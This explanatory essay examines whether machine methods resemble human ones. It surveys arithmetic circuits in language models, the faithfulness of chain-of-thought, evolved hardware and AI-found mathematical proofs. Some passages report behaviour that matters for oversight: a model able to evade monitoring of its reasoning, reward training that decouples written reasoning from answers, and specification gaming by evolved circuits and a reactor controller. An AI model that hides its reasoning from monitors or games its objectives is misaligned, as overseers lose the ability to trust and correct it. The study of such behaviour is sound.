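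Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the models do. Nikankin and colleagues treat a unit that responds when a total ends in 5 as a rule of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as a reading from the circle of period 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths fit both descriptions. The approximate path resembles the rules about ranges, or a rough reading of the line, and the last-digit path resembles the rules about remainders, or a reading of the circle. All three studies find that a coarse estimate and exact information about digits combine late in the model, and none finds a carried 1.

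The factual disagreement is whether the later units all depend on a single representation of the total. The evidence that they do is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the spiral for the total had less effect on the answer. The spiral does less well outside addition and subtraction, and it was worse than the general statistical summary when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve a simple equation. That fits Nikankin and colleagues' view that periodic features are only part of a wider mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

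A sharper test would be to alter only the period-10 part of the total halfway through the model. If the later units depend on it, the answer's last digit should change to match, while its rough size stays the same.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) swaps internal activity between problems to see where a model uses each number and the plus or minus sign, but still calls a unified account of language-model arithmetic an open problem. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had suggested were involved in adding three numbers. The model did not need four of them, including two whose activity pointed strongly towards particular answers. This result is a reason for caution about all findings in this area.

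### How unfamiliar, and how much of the model

In the terms used here, the clock method is unfamiliar but accessible. Nobody teaches children to add whole numbers by comparing the cosines of five angles, and people wouldn't end up doing so with more time or practice at column addition, so the method looks different in kind. But the mathematics it uses is centuries old, and anyone who has followed the example above can apply it to 60 + 80. The pizza method and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths are also unfamiliar but accessible. The two paths are close to what people already do when they estimate a total and then check the last digit.

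Some of the strangeness of these methods comes from how developers feed numbers in. Nanda's network received numbers as 113 symbols with no digits, and the open language models in these tests also received each number as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. No one has tested what methods people would devise if given 113 meaningless symbols and a few thousand sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that even ordinary decimal notation is a kind of spiral, since the units digit repeats every 10 and the tens digit every 100.

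The methods recovered so far are only weak evidence that people can understand the rest, because researchers count a method as recovered only once they understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that when a network learns an algorithm that works on new cases, people can understand that algorithm. They argue that this whole line of research depends on the conjecture. The methods researchers couldn't understand are among the cases left unexplained, such as the networks without circles and the 9% of important units in Llama3-8B that matched no rule. When Nikankin and colleagues inspected those units by hand, they found no clearly identifiable pattern.

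Those remainders grow with the size of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely shown how to follow a method as it forms. Even there, with a tiny network, one task and a known right answer for every question, the analysis took a great deal of manual work. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also takes as given where the model directs its attention, so in the citation example it shows how the model gets a year ending in 5 from a 6 and a 9, but not how the model works out that a journal reference calls for addition.

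## What models' written reasoning reveals about their methods

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing anything down, then described carrying a 1, which its network had not done. Newer language models, called reasoning models, write intermediate text before they answer, sometimes dozens of pages. This text could be better evidence of a method than an explanation given afterwards, because it can help produce the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a written subtotal is available to every later step.

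### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a simple way to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a language model that had learned to predict text and gave it maths, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound, or even readable. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

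Training scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all of them have the right format, each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of a correct attempt more likely, so it reinforces useful steps, idle remarks and lucky mistakes equally.

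The training includes a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, which indirectly favours ordinary prose. But DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the model's language could still change gradually.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

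DeepSeek had argued that training on human solutions would stop a model from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". However, most of what it reports about R1-Zero's reasoning is familiar. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, and "wait" became frequent only after step 8,000. Teachers tell pupils to stop and check their work too. (DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, which may explain part of the late rise.)

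Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero didn't start from nothing. DeepSeek gave it no human worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on a huge number of web pages and e-books, including many examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have mostly selected habits that the model had already learned from human writing. The mixing of languages also has an ordinary explanation, since most of that text was in English or Chinese. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought.

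### The cost of readable reasoning

DeepSeek began training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of the model's words that were in the intended language.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with seven billion weights. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. So mixing languages wasn't necessary for this model's maths. The small drop in coding scores could mean that mixing helped there, or that the new reward competed with the reward for correct answers.

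The finished models are harder to compare. R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), but worse on a Chinese maths competition (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Their training differed in too many ways to blame R1's lower scores on readability.

When DeepSeek collected about 600,000 examples of reasoning for a later round of R1's training, it also threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators also corrected some of R1-Zero's reasoning before DeepSeek reused it. If R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud, this is partly because DeepSeek trained it to. Like R1-Zero's mixed languages, R1's style is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's method is human.

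### Planning and improvising

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in an article published by Mint that people usually outline a plan before a difficult calculation, while language models run as a "stream of consciousness". The models write what seems to come next, and the result reads more like improvised dialogue than a script.

One of DeepSeek's published worked examples fits this description. The problem is to find the whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. The reasoning first treats the sum as a path across a grid, then switches to calculus and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289). A comment that this seems too simple leads to a recheck of the steps and eventually to the answer, n = 12. The tidy solution that follows leaves out the doubts.

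Mathematicians also meander on scrap paper before they write a clean proof, so comparing a model's reasoning with their drafts would be fairer. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician interviewed for the same article, describes people digging around for unusual ideas when they consider other approaches. Text that looks improvised may still follow an internal plan. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied produces one move at a time, but it represents later moves while choosing the first. Tao knows both kinds of work well, so his comparison is good evidence about the visible strategy, but the procedure behind it could be more or less planned than it looks.

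### Three explanations for odd text

Some reasoning text is much stranger than a stream of consciousness. There are at least three possible explanations, which predict different results when a researcher tampers with the text:

- It may be a useful private shorthand. In that case, the text stands for something relevant to the problem, and changing it should change the answer to match. People could in principle learn to read it.
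- It may be a harmless by-product that training never removed because nothing penalised it. Deleting it or rewriting it in plain English should then make no difference to accuracy.
- The model may be doing useful computation that the words don't describe. Cutting the text should then hurt accuracy, although quite different text might serve just as well.

A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* predicts that odd text in models' written reasoning will turn out to be unused in one training set-up, replaceable in another and necessary in a third.

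### Gibberish from a faulty server

The best-known example of illegible reasoning in a freely available model turned out to be mostly a technical fault. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested several models, including R1, R1-Zero and Qwen models. R1 answered 100 GPQA questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each piece of reasoning was. The average score was 4.3, and 29.4% of the texts scored above 7. One of them included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

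Anyone can download R1, and Jose had used a copy hosted by the company Targon. A writer who goes by nostalgebraist suspected that this copy was badly configured and repeated the experiment with another host, Novita. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that the average illegibility score fell to about 2.3 and that no text scored above 5.

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
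|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The accuracy gap was widest on the questions where Targon's copy wrote its least legible reasoning. That copy got 78% of them wrong, compared with 48% for Novita's. If the gibberish had been an efficient shorthand, the copy that used it would probably have done at least as well on those questions.

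Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also reported that the grader had sometimes given high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. But Jose still thinks other experiments in the paper suggest that models get some use out of illegible text. Such text might help a model more than no text, but less than clear text would. nostalgebraist agrees that the new results leave this open and suspects that the gibberish was useless, but didn't test it. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with accuracy overall.

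The re-run removes the main reason to think that R1 developed a private language, but it doesn't cover every model. nostalgebraist describes a different oddity in OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning starts out strange but readable and then becomes much harder to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also treats illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models as real, and describes how hard it is to reproduce in open models.

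### Words as storage

Calculation tasks provide better evidence that written reasoning can work as a shorthand. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) studied written reasoning on long multiplication and on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. Removing every token except numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. In these tasks, accuracy depended mostly on the intermediate results rather than the words connecting them.

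Those results didn't have to be human-readable. In another experiment, the researchers encoded each complete number as a single special token. Models trained this way did even better than the ordinary ones at multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on dynamic programming problems with larger numbers. The tokens still stood for ordinary subtotals, so only the notation was unfamiliar.

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes reading a model's written reasoning as tokens that carry the state of a computation from one step to the next. Their meaning in English may have little to do with that state. Suppose a model wrote "wait" whenever a subtotal was odd and "so" whenever it was even. Swapping the two words could change the answer, but a reader would see only hesitation. The proposal doesn't by itself show that any particular model uses words this way.

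### Mazes with the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps need to have anything to do with the problem. They chose mazes because a program can check every written step. Their models learned from records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and gives each one a score. The score is the number of steps taken to reach the square plus its distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If a square is five steps from the start, and the goal is three squares across and four up from it, its score is 5 + 7 = 12. A* explores the square with the lowest score first. The record lists each square A* adds or explores, along with the two numbers that make up its score.

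The researchers trained transformers from random weights on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from each maze's own search record followed by its correct route. For others, the researchers shuffled the records, so each maze had an unrelated maze's search record but its own correct route. Some mazes had branching corridors and no loops, and others had randomly placed walls. The researchers then trained the models further with rewards, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek.

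| Mazes | Records in training | Solved | Valid records among correct answers | Solved after reward training | Valid records after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Branching | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Branching | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

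A model trained on swapped records produced no valid searches of the mazes it was given, though a reader might well conclude from the A* notation in its output that it had searched them. The experiment shows that reasoning text can improve a model's answers without being relevant to the problem.

The text still mattered, at least for the branching mazes, since the model trained without records solved only 10% of them. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, with the results of earlier passes still available, so it may have worked out the route while writing about irrelevant squares. The records may instead have taught the model something general about mazes during training. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the text works like an addition to the question that makes the problem more like those the model has seen. The accuracy figures fit all three explanations.

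The researchers deliberately made the reasoning text irrelevant in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning text is irrelevant too. The model that learned from correct records of branching mazes wrote a valid search for nearly every maze it solved, even though one illegal step makes a whole record invalid. But the link between steps and answers weakened on harder problems. In a separate test with longer searches than any in training, a model solved 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and only 51.8% of those correct answers came with a valid record.

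The effect of reward training matters more because this training is closest to how developers train reasoning models. After reward training, the model trained on correct records solved many more mazes with random walls, but the share of its records that were valid fell by almost half. Rewarding only the answer can therefore weaken the connection between what a model writes and how it reaches its answer. The records for branching mazes stayed valid, so this doesn't always happen.

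The length of the written reasoning was also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, although people often treat it as one. When the researchers tested a model trained on branching mazes on 100 grids with no walls, which a child could solve, it solved only five, and in many cases it wrote until it reached its length limit. Those failures suggest that the model had not learned A* as a general method, even though it could write out valid searches of mazes like those it was trained on.

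These were small models trained on one task. The researchers report largely consistent results from a general language model with eight billion weights, but that model still differs greatly from the systems people use.

### What developers reported in 2026

Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the most capable models. As *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out, some developers show users only a summary of the intermediate text. Much of the evidence about these models therefore comes from their developers.

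When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reported. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also said that the model could evade monitoring of its reasoning under some conditions, but that this finding came largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so. The company had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text on another subject.

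These reports make written reasoning less reliable as evidence of method, but they don't show that Astra normally reasons in a private code. Written reasoning also has to meet different standards for monitoring and for explanation. It could show that a model intends to break a rule without describing how the model solves an equation, or the reverse.

A change in model design could make written reasoning reveal less of a model's method. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. The more computation a model does between tokens, the more of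 its method the text can leave out, even if everything written is accurate. Researchers would then rely more on probes and interventions, which don't need the model to write anything down.

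## Unexpected solutions in engineering and science

Some machine methods produce something people can examine part by part, such as a circuit, an optical instrument or a formula. If it works and nobody would have designed it that way, specialists can study it for as long as they like. They publish their findings as case reports. A single case can establish that a strange method exists and how far people got in explaining it, but even many cases provide little evidence of how common such methods are.

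### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to produce a circuit that would hold its output at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and at another for a 10 kHz tone. He used a reconfigurable chip with a 64-by-64 grid of cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The circuit could occupy only a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and could not use a clock or any parts outside the chip. The task was difficult, and many people thought it impossible. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the cycles the circuit had to tell apart.

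Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the circuit rather than designing it himself. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the better ones. A string of 1,800 bits described the circuit in the corner of the chip, and he began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from combining and randomly altering the higher-scoring ones. After about 4,100 generations, which took less than three weeks, the output switched cleanly between zero and five volts.

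To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at constant values, keeping each freeze only if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of those had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet freezing that cell made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

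Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what the whole circuit will do. The algorithm scored only the circuit's behaviour, so nothing discouraged side effects between the parts. The resulting design is different in kind from ordinary digital design. Engineers wouldn't reach it by spending more time on their usual method, because that method rules out the interactions the design depends on.

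Thompson's circuit was less fragile than accounts of it tend to suggest. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of that chip. In Thompson's own tests, the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it had been exposed to during evolution, and its output flickered briefly when the chip was at 23.5°C or 43°C. When he loaded the best design onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. So the design did depend on small physical differences between supposedly identical cells, but he didn't try it on a second chip in this study.

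### Better answers and badly set goals

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 cases of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms, choosing them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues later collected 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them new. Both groups selected for surprise, and neither can say how many uneventful experiments were run for each surprising one. But Lehman and colleagues point out that many odd results are never published, because researchers usually fix whatever went wrong and report only the final, successful experiment.

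The collections include some machine answers that are better solutions to the task people had in mind, and others that score well only because people specified the task badly.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built simple robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and used evolution to set how strongly each sensor drove each wheel. In the textbook solution for driving towards a light, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers by small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, tightening or loosening the curve as the brightness changed. This method kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot couldn't correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

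The researchers could explain why evolution had produced spinning. A very large share of the possible settings lead to it, while only a tiny share have the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs. A random search is therefore more likely to find spinning, whether or not it is better. The method was unfamiliar, but anyone can understand it from a drawing of the robot's path.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's evolved radio is an example of a badly specified goal. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, at 25 kHz, and deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to the target frequency and steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board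 as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The signal happened to look steady over the two milliseconds that the score covered.

The circuit hadn't mastered the task, though its solution was ingenious in a sense and few people would have thought of it. Like the skin-cancer program that relied on rulers, it depended on something that happened to be present when it was scored. A real oscillator would keep its rhythm in a room with no computers. Changing the conditions that scoring leaves fixed is a good general test of whether a surprising solution shows mastery.

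A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in place. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network to control the coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists there hadn't thought possible. However, it did so partly with coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked them not to do this again, so the researchers retrained the network without those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.

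The first controller did what its developers had asked on real equipment, so the result wasn't a measurement artifact. But human engineers already knew about the coils and had avoided them for a good reason. The strategy looked non-human because the controller had no rule about wear and tear, and the retrained controller's success suggests that the strange part of the strategy was never essential.

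### Experiments that physicists had to decipher

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program assembled virtual lasers, crystals and beam splitters at random and calculated the result. When an arrangement produced something useful, the program saved the arrangement as a part for later designs.

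Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, which can be pictured as both red, both green or both blue. Two pairs would allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which Krenn took to be the limit. A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would supply one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, all four photons came from the same crystal, but it was undetermined which one, so the crystal of origin became another property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s. Part of the surprise came from Krenn's not knowing about that technique, but Dharna and colleagues quote him as saying that nobody had connected it to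 this kind of entanglement before.

The explanation proved more useful than the design. Krenn's group extended the idea to many other experiments by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, and found the same sequence in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Physicists can now translate questions about these experiments into graphs, answer them there and translate the answers back, without using the machine.

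Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) tried something similar on a much larger instrument in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. Existing detectors split a laser beam between two long arms, recombine it and look for minute changes in the arms' relative length. The researchers' program started from large networks of optical components and adjusted settings such as mirror reflectivity and laser power to make the simulated detector more sensitive. Some of its designs outperformed the best human designs under realistic constraints, and could detect some kinds of event across up to 50 times the volume of space. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a 50-fold increase means seeing about 3.7 times as far.

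Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the program's early designs were too complicated for people to comprehend. The team had to clean them up to understand them. One design included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The physicists eventually traced the ring to a little-known theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise, which Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried to build.

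So a design that first looked alien contained at least one idea that people had already thought of. The researchers published 50 of the best designs as a "zoo" for others to study, but explaining a few of them doesn't guarantee that the rest will be as easy to explain. The claimed gains come from simulations, not working detectors. Like Thompson's algorithm, the program searches for one good design at a time and doesn't acquire a physicist's general skill at designing instruments. These cases are therefore better evidence that programs can produce strange designs than that they learn in strange ways.

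### A cue that eye specialists had missed

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 284,000 patients. The networks could estimate a patient's age to within about three and a quarter years on average. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, they could tell which was which 97% of the time. This surprised doctors, because eye specialists didn't know that the photographs contained this information.

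The researchers produced maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction. For predictions of sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula, at the centre of vision, though some signal also seemed to come from throughout the retina. Together, these areas cover most of what the image shows. Maps of this kind show where the useful information may be but do not identify it.

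Later studies narrowed down which features of the retina indicate sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, found that their network was 85% accurate on healthy eyes but only 69% accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. This suggests that the fovea matters, although diseased eyes may differ in other ways too. Yamashita and colleagues (2020) combined ordinary measurements from photographs, such as colour and the angles of blood vessels, in a formula that identified sex with about 78% accuracy. Much of the signal may therefore consist of many small differences, none of which would stand out to a doctor. Doctors also have no reason to guess a patient's sex from a retina.

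In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell male from female eyes in photographs. They studied maps of what influenced its answers and listed 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third. In men, for instance, the visible blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling the eyes apart. After the lesson, they did significantly better.

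Doctors could therefore use at least some of the information in the photographs once they knew what to look for. The study doesn't establish, however, that they had learned the network's method. The tests confirmed that the five differences exist in eyes and that people can use them, but showing that the network also relies on them would require an intervention, such as altering only the vessels in a photograph.

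### A learning rule with unnamed predictions

People usually invent the rules by which machines learn. In reinforcement learning, many of these rules train a system to predict the total reward it can expect from its current position, called the value, and then to prefer actions that lead to higher value. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that worked out much of the learning rule for itself.

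The researchers' learners chose actions and made some standard predictions, including value. They also produced extra sets of numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning. A second network observed a stretch of a learner's outputs and rewards, then set targets for adjusting both its actions and its predictions. The researchers trained this second network on many learners at once, across 57 Atari video games, so that learners following its targets would earn more reward. The resulting learning rule outperformed established human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

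It is only partly clear what the extra numbers predict. They didn't match value or any other standard quantity, but they often rose shortly before a large reward or a change in how certain the learner was about its next action. They also contained information about these events that the learner's value estimates and action choices lacked. This makes them good candidates for machine concepts without human names, especially since the rule trains learners to use them.

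The rule uses these numbers in a more familiar way. It builds the target for an earlier prediction partly from later predictions, much as TD-Gammon's training did. The researchers had also designed the framework, including which information the second network received. The rule therefore seems to use a new quantity in a partly familiar procedure. Nobody has yet given a short definition of that quantity, but the rule is recent, and the few early analyses are far from enough to call the quantity inaccessible.

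### Improving on a machine's multiplication

In matrix multiplication, people built on a machine's result without having to explain how the machine found it. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications but more additions. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method.

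*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero that treats the search for a shorter method as a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the method, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5-by-5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it lowered the record from 98 to 96.

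Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the 5-by-5 record to 95 multiplications. They used a computer program with no neural network to rewrite AlphaTensor's method, step by step, into other valid methods until they reached one from which they could remove a multiplication.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests determine which to keep. In 2025 it found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices that needs 48 multiplications and isn't restricted to arithmetic modulo 2. The method used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed it into one that uses only ordinary fractions and still needs 48 multiplications.

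These improvements were possible because a multiplication method is completely explicit. Anyone can check it by expanding the algebra, and a mathematician can rearrange it without knowing why AlphaTensor selected one move over another. People can therefore master a solution found by a machine even if they cannot explain how the machine found it.

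## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

A mathematical proof is as explicit as a method for multiplying matrices, but mathematicians also want it to show why the result is true. A machine-found proof can be judged separately on whether its idea is new, whether the search was unlike a person's, how long the proof is, and whether people can follow it. Length is not a reliable sign of how strange a proof's ideas are, since even a very long proof may consist of familiar steps.

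The four results discussed here are all successes that someone chose to announce. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that most public evidence about AI and mathematics is biased towards successes, and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. He cites one controlled test, the First Proof project, which gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that expert referees passed. So the successes aren't flukes, but they don't show how often such systems fail.

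### Known tools in new places

GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, found a proof for a problem about primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100, since doubling any of them gives more than 100. Specialists working on the problem had all begun with the same step, but the model began differently and used a formula that mathematicians already knew.

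This resembles slotting in backgammon, where experts had settled on one opening and few knew what would follow from another. The decision to use that formula there was new, but the proof needed no new concept. A finished proof doesn't record how many other starting points the model tried first, so readers can't tell from it whether the search was unlike a person's.

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when you place n points on a flat surface. In a large square grid with unit spacing, most points are one unit from four others, which makes about 2n pairs. You can get more pairs by shrinking the grid until some longer distance becomes the unit. If that distance was originally √65, each point far from the edges is one unit from 16 others, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each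 sum gives eight directions. That makes about 8n pairs.

Larger grids allow distances with even more of these sums, so the count can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the count would eventually stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had disproved the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers.

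Erdős's grid already relies on one of the simplest of those systems. The ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares come from the ways it factorises once you allow numbers such as 8 + i, where i is the square root of −1, so that 65 = (8 + i)(8 − i). Number theory had therefore already been applied to this problem, but people had underestimated how much it could achieve. A language model is trained on many texts in both geometry and number theory, which plausibly helped. If so, its advantage was breadth, which a team with specialists in both fields could match.

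### Claude's bound on the zeta zeros

A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. Adding up 1/log n for every whole number n from 2 to some limit gives a good estimate of how many primes there are below that limit. For a million, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

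The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and then extended to nearly all complex numbers s. You can picture a complex number as a point on a plane, with its real part as the horizontal coordinate. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½.

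Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%, and published an account of the search. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all of these zeros lie on the line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner, who mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going", told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are further instances of the model working on parts of the problem. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed each other's work.

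The new bound combined earlier work. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques that assumed the hypothesis was true, and several mathematicians had recently found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with Enrico Bombieri's 2000 paper, which set up a quadratic form, a kind of formula whose values can be positive or negative. Zeros on the line account for a positive part of the form, and zeros off the line account for a negative part. An inequality then limits the sizes of these parts using two totals.

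A simple inequality of this kind works for any list of numbers. If the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, you can tell from those two totals alone that at least 10²/20 = 5 of the numbers are positive. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was to treat the positive and negative parts together.

None of this needed a concept that number theorists lacked. The search also seems to differ from human research more in amount than in kind, since research groups try out ideas, test them numerically and ask colleagues to find the mistakes. But few people would persist through 650 failures in so short a time. Claude's explanation of how it reached the result calls for the same caution as its explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, which are better evidence because they record the work as it happened.

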